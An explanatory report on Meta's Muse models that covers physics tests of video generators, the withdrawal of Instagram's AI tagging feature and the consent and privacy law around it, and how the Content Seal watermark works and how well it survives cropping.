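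A program then compared the generated video with the real one, checking where, when and how much things moved. Two real recordings of the same event are never identical, so the researchers counted the agreement between the two real takes as 100 percent. The table gives some of their results on this test, called Physics-IQ. It also includes Magi-1, a later model that its developer, the Chinese company Sand AI, tested in 2025.

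| Model | What it received | Physics-IQ score |
|---|---|---|
| Magi-1 | Video | 56.0% |
| Magi-1 | One frame | 30.2% |
| VideoPoet (Google) | Video | 29.5% |
| Runway Gen-3 | One frame | 22.8% |
| VideoPoet (Google) | One frame | 20.3% |
| Sora (OpenAI) | One frame | 10.0% |

Sora had the lowest score but made the most realistic videos. The researchers showed a language model pairs of real and generated videos and asked it to pick out the generated one. With Sora's videos, it was right only 55.6 percent of the time, barely better than guessing. A video can therefore look real and still show the wrong outcome. Muse Video's Arena rating is also a limited measure of whether its videos show the right outcome, since Arena's voters have no recording of the real event to compare them with.

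The scores probably understate what some of the models had learned about physics. One frame doesn't show how fast a ball is rolling, so a model can generate a reasonable speed and still lose points. Magi-1's score almost doubled when it received video instead of a single frame. The test also penalises details that have little to do with physics, such as a camera that moves when it should stay still. But these problems cannot explain all of the low scores, because many of the events, such as a row of dominoes falling over, have outcomes that anyone could predict from a picture.

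LeCun's side has its own physics tests, which measure surprise. Each test shows a model two nearly identical clips, one possible and one impossible, such as a ball that rolls behind a screen and is gone when the screen drops. If the model has learned that objects don't vanish, its predictions should be less accurate for the impossible clip. In *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos* (2025), Garrido, Ballas and colleagues at Meta reported that V-JEPA, the predecessor of V-JEPA 2, identified the impossible clip in 98 percent of pairs on the IntPhys test. A model that predicted pixels and several language models that could process video scored close to the 50 percent expected from guessing.

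That apparent win for abstract prediction did not hold up on a harder test. *IntPhys 2* (Bordes, Garrido and colleagues, 2025) uses more complex and realistic scenes, and most of the models tested on it, including Meta's own, scored at or not far above 50 percent, while people were almost always right. The pixel-predicting model in the earlier study was also not a modern video generator like Veo or Sora, so the 98 percent result doesn't show which approach is better.

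These experiments are from 2024 and 2025, and none of them tested Muse Video. Video generators have improved a lot since then. Meta admits that Muse Video has trouble with fast physical motion, which suggests that it still makes some of the same kinds of mistakes but doesn't show how many.

### What this means for Mango

The accounts of the December 2025 session describe Mango and Meta's early work on world models as separate efforts. Muse Video is consistent with this because it takes a written prompt, and nothing in Meta's preview suggests that a user or robot can enter actions as the scene unfolds.

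It is less clear what Wang meant by "early", since Meta had published V-JEPA 2 six months before the session and its researchers had studied world models for years. Wang may have been talking about his own group, or about turning the research into a product. LeCun, Meta's best-known advocate of world models, had left in November 2025, arguing that the industry's focus on large language models would lead to a dead end. He co-founded AMI Labs in Paris to build world models. Its founding date is 15 December, three days before Wang spoke to Meta's staff.

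AMI Labs raised $1.03 billion in March 2026, although it doesn't expect to sell a product for about five years. Mike Rabbat, who co-wrote *V-JEPA 2*, became its vice president for world models. LeCun's criticism of language models was broader than his objection to video generators, and there is no evidence that Mango caused him to leave. But the video model Wang described to staff used the approach LeCun had criticised.

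Meta could still use Muse Video as the starting point for a world model, much as the V-JEPA 2 team adapted Cosmos to a robot arm. It would have to train the model on video paired with actions and make it generate video forwards in time. A good test would give the adapted model the same opening scene with several different actions and compare its predictions with recordings of what each action did. Meta has not published such a test for Muse Video.

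## Why did Meta withdraw the Instagram tagging feature?

The tagging feature let people put someone else into an AI picture by naming that person's public Instagram account. Meta launched it with Muse Image on 7 July 2026 and withdrew it on 10 July, after actors, privacy groups and ordinary users objected that Meta had not asked account holders for permission. Muse Image remains available, and people can still upload photos of others to it.

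### How tagging worked

Users of the Meta AI app could type @ and an Instagram username in a prompt, and Muse Image would use that account's public photos as references to draw the person in a new scene. Meta's original announcement suggested using the feature to make event invitations, personalised graphics and mock-ups of joint creative projects. Meta has since deleted that passage, but Tubefilter's *Meta’s latest feature uses Instagram content for AI fodder* (2026) reproduces it.

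Users could also ask for a particular outfit or setting. A CNET reporter put a colleague's face on a pirate in less than a minute, according to the Identity Theft Resource Center's *Ex-Muse Me?* (2026). The colleague did not know until someone told her, because Meta did not notify people when others used their photos.

The feature covered every adult's public account unless the account holder opted out. Meta excluded private accounts and those of users under 18, but the exclusions applied to accounts, not to the people in the photos. *Meta's Muse Image Faces Backlash Over Instagram Consent* (Ticong, 2026) points out that Meta did not explain what would happen to a child in an adult's public post. An adult with a private account could have had the same problem if a friend posted a group photo publicly.

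To opt out, people had to open Instagram's settings, find "Sharing and reuse", and turn off one switch for posts and another for reels. The switch for posts also covered the profile photo. FindLaw told readers to use the mobile app because the desktop site did not show the switches. The day after the launch, MacRumors' *Meta's New AI Image Tool Can Use Your Public Instagram Photos* (2026) reported that Meta was still rolling out the switches, so some people may not have been able to opt out yet.

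Opting out applied only to future images. Meta did not delete images people had already made, and without notifications, account holders could not tell whether any existed.

### The three days from launch to withdrawal

Meta announced the feature on a Tuesday morning. By Wednesday evening, Creative Artists Agency (CAA) had complained to the company on behalf of its clients, who include many film and television stars. It demanded that nobody use a person's likeness, voice or creative work without "clear, documented consent" (Ray, 2026, *CAA Calls on Meta to Tighten Muse AI Likeness Protections*). CAA also wanted artists to be able to set their own terms, monitor how people used their likeness, and prevent false endorsements.

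On Thursday SAG-AFTRA, the American actors' union, advised its members and all other Instagram users to opt out. It called anything less than a "clear and conspicuous opt-in" unacceptable, according to Bueno Rebolledo and Dey in *Meta scraps AI image feature days after launch following privacy backlash*. The actor Hannah Einbinder also urged people to turn the feature off.

The consumer group Public Citizen objected on behalf of the general public. In *Meta AI Image Generation Feature Is an Egregious Invasion of User Privacy*, J.B. Branch, who directs the group's federal AI policy work, accused Meta of burying the opt-out in its settings. Branch asked Congress to require companies to get people's consent before using their likeness in AI products.

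The feature also worried people outside the United States. The Good Law Project, a British nonprofit, published a video on how to turn it off. AdNews' *Meta muzzles Muse* (2026) reported that Allegra Spender, an independent Australian MP, opted out and criticised the automatic enrolment.

Meta at first defended the feature. A spokesperson said it had strong safeguards and that opting out took "just a couple clicks", according to Tubefilter. Alexandr Wang was more cautious, telling Axios that Meta was receiving a lot of feedback and "being thoughtful about what the next steps for that product should be" (*Meta's new AI image maker draws fire over consent*).

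Meta announced the withdrawal at 3:45 p.m. Pacific time on Friday, about 77 hours after the launch. It said it had meant to offer a useful creative tool and give people control over their public content, but had heard that the feature "missed the mark". SAG-AFTRA welcomed the decision as "the responsible thing to do".

Clara Fulks, a content creator who runs a digital literacy consultancy, suggested in SAN's *Meta suddenly retracts new ‘gross’ AI feature* that scrutiny from India, a large market for Meta, may have been another reason. The Economic Times had reported that the Indian government planned to examine whether the image tool complied with its rules on deepfakes, which are realistic fakes made with AI. India had tightened those rules in February, and platforms there now have three hours to remove unlawful material after someone flags it, according to Hogan Lovells' *India introduces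 mandatory labelling for AI and 3-hour takedown for illegal content*.

The Indian plan may have added to the pressure, but no evidence from inside Meta supports this explanation. Public criticism was probably enough to make Meta withdraw the feature. Instagram depends on celebrities and creators, whose representatives were telling them to restrict the use of their posts. Tagging was also a small part of the product, and Meta could switch it off without retraining the model.

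### What Meta removed and what stayed

Meta removed the option to generate an image by naming someone's Instagram account, but the image model remained available. Some descriptions exaggerate the withdrawal. AdNews wrote that Meta had pulled Muse Image, and a later open letter to Mark Zuckerberg from Public Citizen and other groups mentions the "market removal of Muse".

Users could still upload photos for Muse Image to use after the withdrawal. Meta's *Introducing Muse Image* (2026), which the company updated after the withdrawal, still advertises combining a selfie with a holiday photo, and Meta's technical post lists people among the things Muse Image can take from reference pictures. The practice predates July. On a help page from before Muse Image, Meta told users of its earlier image tool that they could add "yourself or others" to a picture.

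To put a stranger on a pirate ship, a user can therefore save a photo from the stranger's public account and upload it, as long as Meta's filters allow the request. The Instagram switches probably don't prevent this, because Muse Image receives the photo from the user's phone. Removing tagging made such pictures less convenient to produce, and Meta no longer invites users to make them from other people's accounts.

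The status of other forms of reuse is less clear. Instagram's remix, template and sticker features let people build on someone else's public post. Fulks told SAN that remixing was still on by default after 10 July and that Meta had not removed the pictures people made through tagging. SAN concluded that public accounts were still available for AI-generated images unless their owners opted out. But this relies largely on what Fulks said, and Meta did not answer SAN's request for comment.

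### Permission first, or a right to refuse?

Meta argued that an opt-out left people in control because they could turn the feature off or make their accounts private. An opt-out had a practical advantage too. Few people look through their settings to switch on something new, so most attempts to tag someone would have failed if Meta had required permission from the start. Many of the pictures would also have been harmless jokes between friends.

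But an opt-out gives control only to people who know about it. Meta included account holders without asking them and did not tell them when someone used their photos. Making an account private was a poor alternative for photographers or shop owners who use Instagram to find customers.

OpenAI's Sora app had already shown that a company could get consent first, since people had to record themselves before friends could put them in videos. Engadget's *Meta's new Muse Image model accepts Instagram accounts as a prompt* described tagging as an attempt to attract some of the interest Sora had received. Sora's system did not prevent all abuse, since users also made videos of celebrities and copyrighted characters. Still, Meta could have required the tagged person's approval, which would have slightly inconvenienced friends making a party invitation but made it much harder for someone to use a stranger's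 face.

Supporters of tagging could argue that the photos were already public. According to Instagram's help page, quoted by MacRumors, anyone on the service can reuse photos and videos from public accounts in certain features, and people may also be able to use them with Meta's AI. Whether this is a good argument depends on what "reuse" means, because viewing a photo, training a model on it and generating a new picture from it have different effects.

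Someone who posts a photo publicly has chosen that picture and clearly agreed to let strangers look at it. Remixes and stickers go beyond viewing, but they still start from something the person posted.

Muse Image was trained partly on public Facebook and Instagram posts, but each photo used in training has only a slight effect on the model. Training can raise questions about permission and payment, but it does not normally enable a model to draw a particular private person from their name. It is also difficult to reverse, while a company can turn off tagging quickly. *Meta's Muse image rollout shows why transparency matters in AI* (2026), by the law firm CMS, lists training on public posts among the concerns that led to the withdrawal. However, withdrawing tagging did not affect training on these posts, which SAN reports Meta's terms still allow.

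Tagging used a person's photos at the time of the request to make a new, recognisable picture of them in a scene that never happened. The picture could suggest that a shop owner had endorsed a product or attended a political rally. Posting a holiday photo does not imply agreement to this, because the generator changes what the person chose to show. Ticong reports that Thorin Klosowski of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, told The Guardian that people who posted photos years ago could not have expected an AI image generator to use them.

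Even the account holder's agreement would not have been enough, because a public account may contain pictures of relatives, customers and passers-by who never agreed.

Tagging made it easier to generate images of other people without their consent, which matters when the harm comes from impulsive jokes and harassment. People could already do this by uploading a saved photo to Muse Image or a rival, but a built-in feature encourages them to do it. SAG-AFTRA made this objection after the withdrawal, calling it "unwise" to offer a feature that encouraged people to make digital replicas of others without consent.

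### Data protection in the EU and UK

Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a photo of an identifiable person is personal data even if it is public, so a company needs a legal basis to use it. One basis is consent; another is "legitimate interests", which requires the company to weigh its own purpose against the effect on the people concerned and usually to let them object. The UK kept very similar rules after leaving the EU.

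Meta has relied on legitimate interests as its legal basis for training AI on Europeans' public posts, a plan Fortune covered in April 2025. In May 2025, a Cologne court refused to stop the training in preliminary proceedings brought by a German consumer organisation. That decision does not settle whether the same basis would cover tagging. Tagging produces a picture of one identifiable person, so the effect on that person would weigh more heavily against Meta than in training, where each photo's influence is spread across a model.

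Article 25 of the GDPR also requires privacy by default, which means that a company's default settings must not make personal data accessible to an indefinite number of people unless the individual takes action. Critics could argue that automatic enrolment in tagging broke this rule. Meta could reply that the photos were already accessible because their owners had made their accounts public. The dispute would depend on whether the rule covers a new use of accessible photos or only access to them.

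The GDPR generally exempts a person who makes a picture for purely private purposes, but the exemption does not cover the company that supplies the tool. According to Consumer NZ, when Meta changed its privacy policy for AI training, it gave advance notice only to Europeans, because European law required it.

### Likeness and biometric laws in the United States

The United States has no general federal law of this kind, so how well a person's likeness is protected depends largely on the state. Section 3344 of California's Civil Code prohibits knowingly using someone's name, voice, photograph or likeness in products or advertising without consent. California courts also recognise a broader right against appropriating a person's identity. These rules clearly cover a fake endorsement in an advertisement. If someone sends a pirate picture to a friend, the case against the friend is much weaker,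 but a plaintiff could argue that Meta itself used the likeness commercially by making it part of a product.

Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act requires a company to give written notice and get a written release before it collects a scan of someone's face geometry. Individuals can sue for $1,000 for a negligent violation and $5,000 for an intentional or reckless one. In a hypothetical class action with a million members, damages at the lower amount would total $1 billion.

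The law does not treat an ordinary photograph as a biometric identifier, but it is harder to say whether software creates one when it turns a face into numbers. In 2024, a federal appeals court ruled in Meta's favour that the "face signatures" from Facebook's former tag-suggestion tool did not meet the law's definition, as Biometric Update's *Meta scores biometric privacy lawsuit win over Facebook non-users* explains. Those signatures were strings of numbers that represented a particular image of a face. An image generator also turns reference photos into numbers, so Meta could use the same defence. But the court covers the western states, and judges in Illinois do not have to follow its ruling.

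Meta has also paid large sums to settle such cases. Loevy's *Meta BIPA Complaint* (2026), a court filing against Meta in another case, lists a $68.5 million settlement over Instagram in Illinois and a $1.4 billion settlement with Texas under that state's biometric law. The settlements don't establish that Meta broke the law.

### Intimate deepfakes

Sexual images have stricter rules. The federal Take It Down Act of 2025 makes it a crime to knowingly publish an intimate image of an identifiable person without consent, including one made with AI. Platforms must remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request. In the UK, sharing intimate deepfakes is a crime, and a law passed in 2025 also criminalizes making them.

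The American law covers only nudity and sexual acts, so it leaves out some harmful pictures. In January 2026, US senators wrote to the heads of Meta and five other companies about AI tools that people were using to make sexualised "bikini" or "non-nude" pictures of others without consent (Office of Senator Schiff, *Oversight Letter on NCII Deepfakes on Social Media*, 2026). The letter came six months before Muse Image, but a tool that worked from a username would have made such pictures easier to produce if its filters had failed. Meta told Axios that the filters were designed to block violent, sexual and defamatory images of real people, but gave no figures for how often they worked.

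### Regulators and lawsuits since July

On 4 August, 39 organisations, including the American Civil Liberties Union and SAG-AFTRA, wrote to Zuckerberg. In Public Citizen's *Meta Must Put Consent Before AI Data Collection* (2026), they asked Meta to promise to get people's consent before using their identity, likeness or voice for AI. They were also concerned that smart glasses might record bystanders. They sent copies to the Federal Trade Commission and congressional oversight committees, but this is not evidence of an investigation.

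Outlook Business' *India vs Meta* (2026) reports that Indian officials questioned Meta in August about deepfakes that reappeared after users had flagged them. The article covers Meta's platforms in general, so it does not show whether the government examined Muse Image, as it reportedly planned to.

On 24 November, the UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), issued a statement about the personal assistant called "Meta Muse", not the Instagram tagging feature. According to the ICO's *Statement on UK launch of Meta Muse* (2026), it had told Meta before the launch that users and the wider public must be able to understand and control how the product uses their data. Meta agreed to a voluntary monitoring and reporting scheme.

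The lawsuit most relevant to Muse Image began on 4 September in a federal court in Illinois. Residents of Illinois and California accuse Meta of using Facebook and Instagram photos without consent to develop NameTag, an unreleased facial recognition system for its smart glasses, and to train Emu and Muse Image. Their lawyers, Wexler Boley & Elgersma (2026), say that Meta extracted biometric information during training and can also extract it from photos in prompts. The plaintiffs want to represent everyone in the United States whose image someone has uploaded to Facebook, Instagram or Meta's image models since September 2021.

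The law firm's summary does not mention tagging. Many people who were tagged would still belong to the proposed class, because their photos were on Instagram. Meta called the suit meritless and said it had been open about using public posts to improve its AI, according to The News International's *Meta sued in class-action lawsuit over using Facebook, Instagram photos* (2026). Meta also said it had not released NameTag to consumers.

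In November Meta asked an Illinois federal judge to dismiss what is very likely the same case. One of its arguments, according to Law360's *Meta Looks To Toss Facial Data AI Training Claims*, is that the plaintiffs cannot show that it used their particular photos. This is hard for any outsider to prove, since Meta has not published a list of the posts it used. People who suspected that someone had tagged them would also find it hard to prove, because Meta never notified them.

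Meta also argues that Illinois' biometric law does not apply to it, because the law exempts certain financial institutions and Meta says its financial services subsidiary brings it within the exemption. If the judge agrees, the Illinois biometric claims will fail regardless of what Meta did with the photos. The California likeness and privacy claims do not depend on that exemption.

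## Can people tell that a picture came from Muse Image?

Meta's detection tool can usually identify a picture made with Muse Image in the Meta AI app or on meta.ai, unless someone has cropped it heavily. The tool detects Content Seal, an invisible watermark in the pixels. In July 2026 Reuters tested 40 pictures, and the tool recognised all of them at first but missed 55 percent after cropping. Meta adds no visible mark, so viewers without the tool have little evidence of where a picture came from.

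### Which pictures carry Content Seal

In its launch post, Meta promises that Muse Image pictures from the Meta AI app and meta.ai will carry the watermark. The post does not mention pictures from Instagram Stories or WhatsApp, where the model is also available. Some news reports described wider coverage than Meta promised. For example, The Next Web's *Meta’s AI detector can’t catch its own cropped fakes* describes the watermark as "baked into every image Muse Image produces".

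It is also unclear whether pictures that developers buy through an API carry the watermark. Runware does not mention Content Seal in its documentation for Muse Image. Customers can add a visible overlay of text or a logo of their choice, but this is separate from Content Seal. A developer could check for the watermark by running an uncropped picture through Meta's tool.

Meta said in July that it would extend the Content Seal watermark to video "soon", but there is no sign that it had done so by early December. Despite its headline, Engadget's *Meta built an AI detection tool to ID images and video* says the tool can only check images.

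Engadget's reporter found that the tool recognised new pictures, edited photos and screenshots of both. It could not identify pictures from earlier versions of Meta AI, and a daily limit stopped the reporter after a handful of uploads. The assistant in the Meta AI app wrongly replied that Meta AI doesn't automatically watermark images. The web tool was still available in October, when Tom's Guide published instructions for using it.

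Meta says a positive result means that someone generated or edited the picture in the Meta AI app or on meta.ai. A real holiday photo with one bin edited out could therefore test positive, just like a fully generated image.

### How Meta's published watermarks work

Content Seal is proprietary, but Meta told Engadget that it had released open-source versions. Meta's open-source watermarks include Pixel Seal, which Souček, Fernandez and colleagues (2025) describe in detail in *Pixel Seal*. Content Seal may work differently, but Pixel Seal shows how Meta's researchers approach watermarking.

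Pixel Seal uses two networks, an embedder and an extractor. The embedder receives a picture and a message of 256 bits (ones and zeros), and produces a faint pattern that represents the message. A program then adds the pattern to the picture:

marked picture = x + α · w · JND(x)

where x is the original picture, w is the pattern, α sets the overall strength, and JND(x) is a map of how much each pixel can change before people notice. ("JND" stands for "just noticeable difference".) The map has high values along edges and low values in smooth areas such as a clear sky. Suppose that a pixel has a brightness of 0.50 on a scale from 0 to 1, the pattern's value there is 0.1, and the map's value is 0.5. With Pixel Seal's final strength of 0.2, the brightness changes by 0.01, to 0.51.

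During training, a program crops, rotates, compresses or otherwise changes the marked picture before the extractor tries to read the message. For each bit, the extractor gives a number between 0 and 1, and training reduces this error:

loss = −average of [m · log(m̃) + (1 − m) · log(1 − m̃)]

where m is the correct bit and m̃ is the extractor's estimate. If the correct bit is 1, an estimate of 0.9 adds about 0.11 to the total before averaging, while an undecided 0.5 adds 0.69. Training uses the error to adjust both networks. The embedder learns to hide the message in a way that survives editing, and the extractor learns to read it from a damaged picture.

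A third network, the discriminator, learns to tell marked pictures from unmarked ones, while the embedder learns to make them indistinguishable. This creates a conflict, since the easiest way to do that is to add no watermark. When the researchers used a faint watermark or the discriminator from the start, the extractor never got more than 50 percent of the bits right, which is no better than guessing. They therefore began with a strong, visible watermark and no discriminator. Once the extractor could read the message reliably, they added the discriminator and gradually made the watermark fainter.

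### How many bits have to match?

A detector can check a picture for a watermark by extracting a message and comparing it with the expected one. It also extracts a message from an unmarked picture, but those bits should be random, so each has a 50 percent chance of matching. If the expected message has 48 bits and all of them must match, the chance of a false alarm is 1 in 2⁴⁸, or about 1 in 281 trillion.

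Such a strict rule would miss a real watermark if editing had damaged even one bit. Allowing up to k wrong bits catches more damaged watermarks but also raises the chance of a false alarm:

false-alarm chance = [C(48, 0) + C(48, 1) + … + C(48, k)] / 2⁴⁸

where C(48, j) is the number of ways to choose which j of the 48 bits are wrong.

| Wrong bits allowed | Chance of a false alarm for one unmarked picture | Expected false alarms in a billion unmarked pictures |
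|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 281 trillion | 0.000004 |
| 3 | 1 in 15 billion | 0.07 |
| 5 | 1 in 146 million | 7 |
| 12 | 1 in 2,800 | 360,000 |

With a longer message, a detector can allow a much larger share of wrong bits and still rarely raise a false alarm. *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking* (2026), a study that put Pixel Seal's watermark on 500 images, counted a watermark as present if more than 75 percent of the bits were right. Allowing a quarter of the bits to be wrong gives a false-alarm chance of 1 in 2,800 with 48 bits, as in the table's last row, and about 1 in 4 quadrillion with 256 bits.

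Souček and colleagues see it as an advantage that engineers can calculate this rate without careful testing on unmarked pictures. But the calculation assumes that an unmarked picture is equally likely to produce any message. If an extractor tended to produce similar messages for all pictures of blue sky, for example, false alarms would be more common than the formula predicts. Testing the extractor on millions of ordinary photos would show whether this happens. Meta did not give Content Seal's message length, threshold or false-alarm rate in the launch post.

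### How well the watermarks survive editing

Meta's researchers tested Pixel Seal on 1,000 pictures from Meta AI and on 121 videos from Movie Gen. The table shows the average share of bits that the extractor read correctly.

| Change to the picture or video | Images | Videos |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
| Brightness, contrast and similar adjustments | 97% | 100% |
| Compression | 98% | 86% |
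| Geometric changes such as cropping | 95% | 97% |
| Cropping, compression and a brightness change together | 91% | 70% |

These are strong results for images, since several rival watermarks did no better than guessing after the combined changes. Pixel Seal was also hard to see, scoring 0.34 on a scale where 1 means that 75 percent of people would notice a difference, although two rivals scored lower.

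Watermarks are harder to detect in video because video compression discards more information. After the combined changes, requiring 75 percent of the bits to match would miss many watermarked videos. Lowering the threshold to 70 percent would catch more of them, and the chance of 256 random bits matching that well is still less than 1 in 10 billion.

Content Seal did worse in outside tests than Pixel Seal's results would suggest. Reuters cropped its 40 Muse Image pictures to between about a third and a half of their original size, according to the reprint in GDN Online. The tool failed to verify 22 of them (55 percent). With such a small sample, the true failure rate for crops like these could be from about 40 to 70 percent. Meta responded that the tool was a preview and that heavy cropping could destroy the signal. Meta had said in its launch post that the signal "stays intact" when someone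 crops a picture, without mentioning a limit.

AI or Not tested Meta's tool on 102 cropped pictures from Meta AI, and the tool recognised 36 of them, or 35 percent. AI or Not sells a competing detector, so it had an interest in making Meta's tool look bad, but its overall result is close to Reuters'. The tool recognised 31 of 50 pictures of people, food and objects but only 5 of 52 landscapes and other scenes. If Content Seal is faint in smooth areas, as Pixel Seal is, a crop that is mostly sky might not keep enough of it, though this is only a guess.

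The gap between these tests and the Pixel Seal results may exist because Content Seal uses a weaker watermark, Meta set a very strict threshold to avoid false alarms, or the crops were more severe. Both sets of figures cover only pictures that came from Meta AI, so they don't measure how often the tool wrongly flags other pictures.

Meta tells users that a negative result means a picture is "unlikely" to have come from the Meta AI app or meta.ai. This is too reassuring for cropped pictures. If someone checks 200 cropped pictures, half of them from Muse Image, and the tool misses 55 percent of the Muse Image pictures but raises no false alarms, then 55 of the 155 pictures with negative results, or 35 percent, came from Muse Image.

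Siwei Lyu, a researcher whom Reuters interviewed, said that resizing, heavy compression and editing, like cropping, can weaken a watermark, depending on its design (University at Buffalo's *Meta AI image detector fails to identify some of its own cropped* (2026)). Lyu had not tested Meta's tool. Someone trying to remove a watermark can damage it more than someone who only crops a photo before posting it.

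People can also forge watermarks. Zhou, Ding and colleagues (2025) warn in *A Content-dependent Watermark for Safeguarding Image Attribution* that forgery could damage an AI company's reputation by making it appear responsible for someone else's picture. A forger could also add an AI watermark to an authentic photo of a politician to make it look fake. There is no evidence that anyone has forged a Content Seal watermark, but the possibility is a reason not to treat a positive result as absolute proof.

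### Visible labels and signed metadata

A company can also add a visible label or attach a signed record to the file. The main standard for signed records is C2PA, from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity. Camera makers and photo-editing companies also use it.

| Method | What it tells a viewer | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Visible label | That AI made or changed the picture, with no tool needed | Anyone can crop it out or paint over it |
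| Signed metadata (C2PA) | Which product made or processed the file, and sometimes what it did | Apps and file conversions can remove it |
| Invisible watermark | That the picture probably came from a particular company's system | Only a compatible detector can read it, and editing can damage it |

To sign a picture, a company computes a digital fingerprint of the file and uses a secret key to create a signature from it. Any C2PA program can then check the signature. If someone alters the picture, the fingerprint no longer matches, but if someone deletes the record, nothing shows that it ever existed. A valid signature also does not prove that a scene is real. Anthropic's *Check if a file was made with Claude* explains that the company's credential shows only that Claude may have made or processed a file, not who the user was or who created the original content.

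OpenAI recommends combining signed metadata with a watermark where possible, because metadata carries more detail and a watermark can survive changes that remove the metadata. But the two can contradict each other. If a photo editor signs new metadata for an AI picture without mentioning AI, the file could have both valid metadata describing ordinary editing and an AI watermark. Software that checks only one of them would miss the conflict.

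Earlier versions of Meta AI put a small logo in the bottom right corner of some pictures, but Muse Image does not. Engadget also reports that Content Seal is not compatible with C2PA or with SynthID, Google's invisible watermark. A person with a suspicious picture may therefore have to try several companies' tools, since a negative result from one doesn't rule out another company's watermark.

Social networks can make this easier by reading the hidden signals and showing a label. Meta may label a post if the file has what its help page calls an "industry-standard signal". IPTC's *AI disclosure on social media a work in progress* describes a March 2026 study by the publication Indicator, in which LinkedIn, Pinterest and YouTube correctly labelled everything from OpenAI's models. Other platforms had significant gaps in their labelling, some involving pictures from Meta AI. The Oversight Board,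 which reviews Meta's content decisions, also said in 2026 it was concerned that Meta was "inconsistently implementing" watermarks on content from its own AI tools. Both criticisms predate Muse Image.

### Article 50 of the EU AI Act

Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act sets separate duties for providers, which develop AI systems, and deployers, which use them. Providers must mark AI-generated pictures, video, sound and text in a form that machines can detect, and deployers must disclose that a deepfake is artificial. People who use AI for purely personal purposes do not count as deployers, so someone who sends a friend an AI-generated portrait has no duty to label it. A shop that advertises with a realistic fake of a celebrity must disclose that the image is artificial.

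These duties began on 2 August 2026, but some providers got more time to meet the marking rule under the Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law that the EU published on 24 July, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026) explains that systems already on the EU market before 2 August had until 2 December to comply. Newer systems had to comply immediately. Meta released Muse Image on 7 July, but did not say in the launch post when each EU country would get it. The marking duty now applies either way.

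The Decoder called it an open question whether a watermark that only machines can read satisfies the Act. An invisible watermark is the right kind of mark for the provider's duty, but Article 50 also requires the marking to be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable as far as technically feasible. Content Seal looks weakest on interoperability, because it does not work with the two established systems. Its losses after cropping also raise doubts about robustness. Regulators would have to consider what is technically feasible, and Pixel Seal's results suggest that Meta could do better.

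An invisible watermark is not enough to meet the deployer's duty, because people who see a deepfake must get clear notice that it is artificial, and most will never put it through a detector. A business that publishes a deepfake made with Muse Image therefore needs to add its own label or make sure the platform shows one. The rules are lighter for obviously artistic or satirical work, where the notice must not spoil the audience's enjoyment.

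Article 50 has no general exception for pictures generated through an API. If Content Seal is missing from those pictures, Meta or the company that builds a product on the model would need to mark them another way. A company that breaks the transparency rules can be fined up to €15 million or 3 percent of its worldwide annual revenue, whichever is higher.

### California's AI Transparency Act

The closest American equivalent to Article 50 is California's AI Transparency Act. Lawmakers passed it in 2024 and later moved its start date to 2 August 2026, the same day as Article 50. It covers companies whose image, video or audio generators are available in California and have more than a million monthly users, so it should apply to Meta.

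The Act requires these companies to put a hidden disclosure in each picture, provide a free public tool to detect it, and give users the option of adding a visible label. Content Seal and Meta's detection tool broadly match the first two requirements, but could fall short on some details. The hidden disclosure has to include or link to the company's name, the system's name and version, the time of creation and a unique identifier, as far as is technically feasible. A 256-bit message could hold an identifier that points to such a record, but the results Engadget describes show only that the picture came from Meta AI. The daily limit on checks could also be a problem, because the Act permits limits on access only to protect the security or integrity of the AI system.

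From January 2027, California will also require large online platforms to detect provenance data that follows widely adopted standards and show it to users. Instagram would then have to show C2PA records attached to pictures from other companies' generators. A proprietary watermark such as Content Seal might not count as standard provenance data, so other platforms might not have to look for it.
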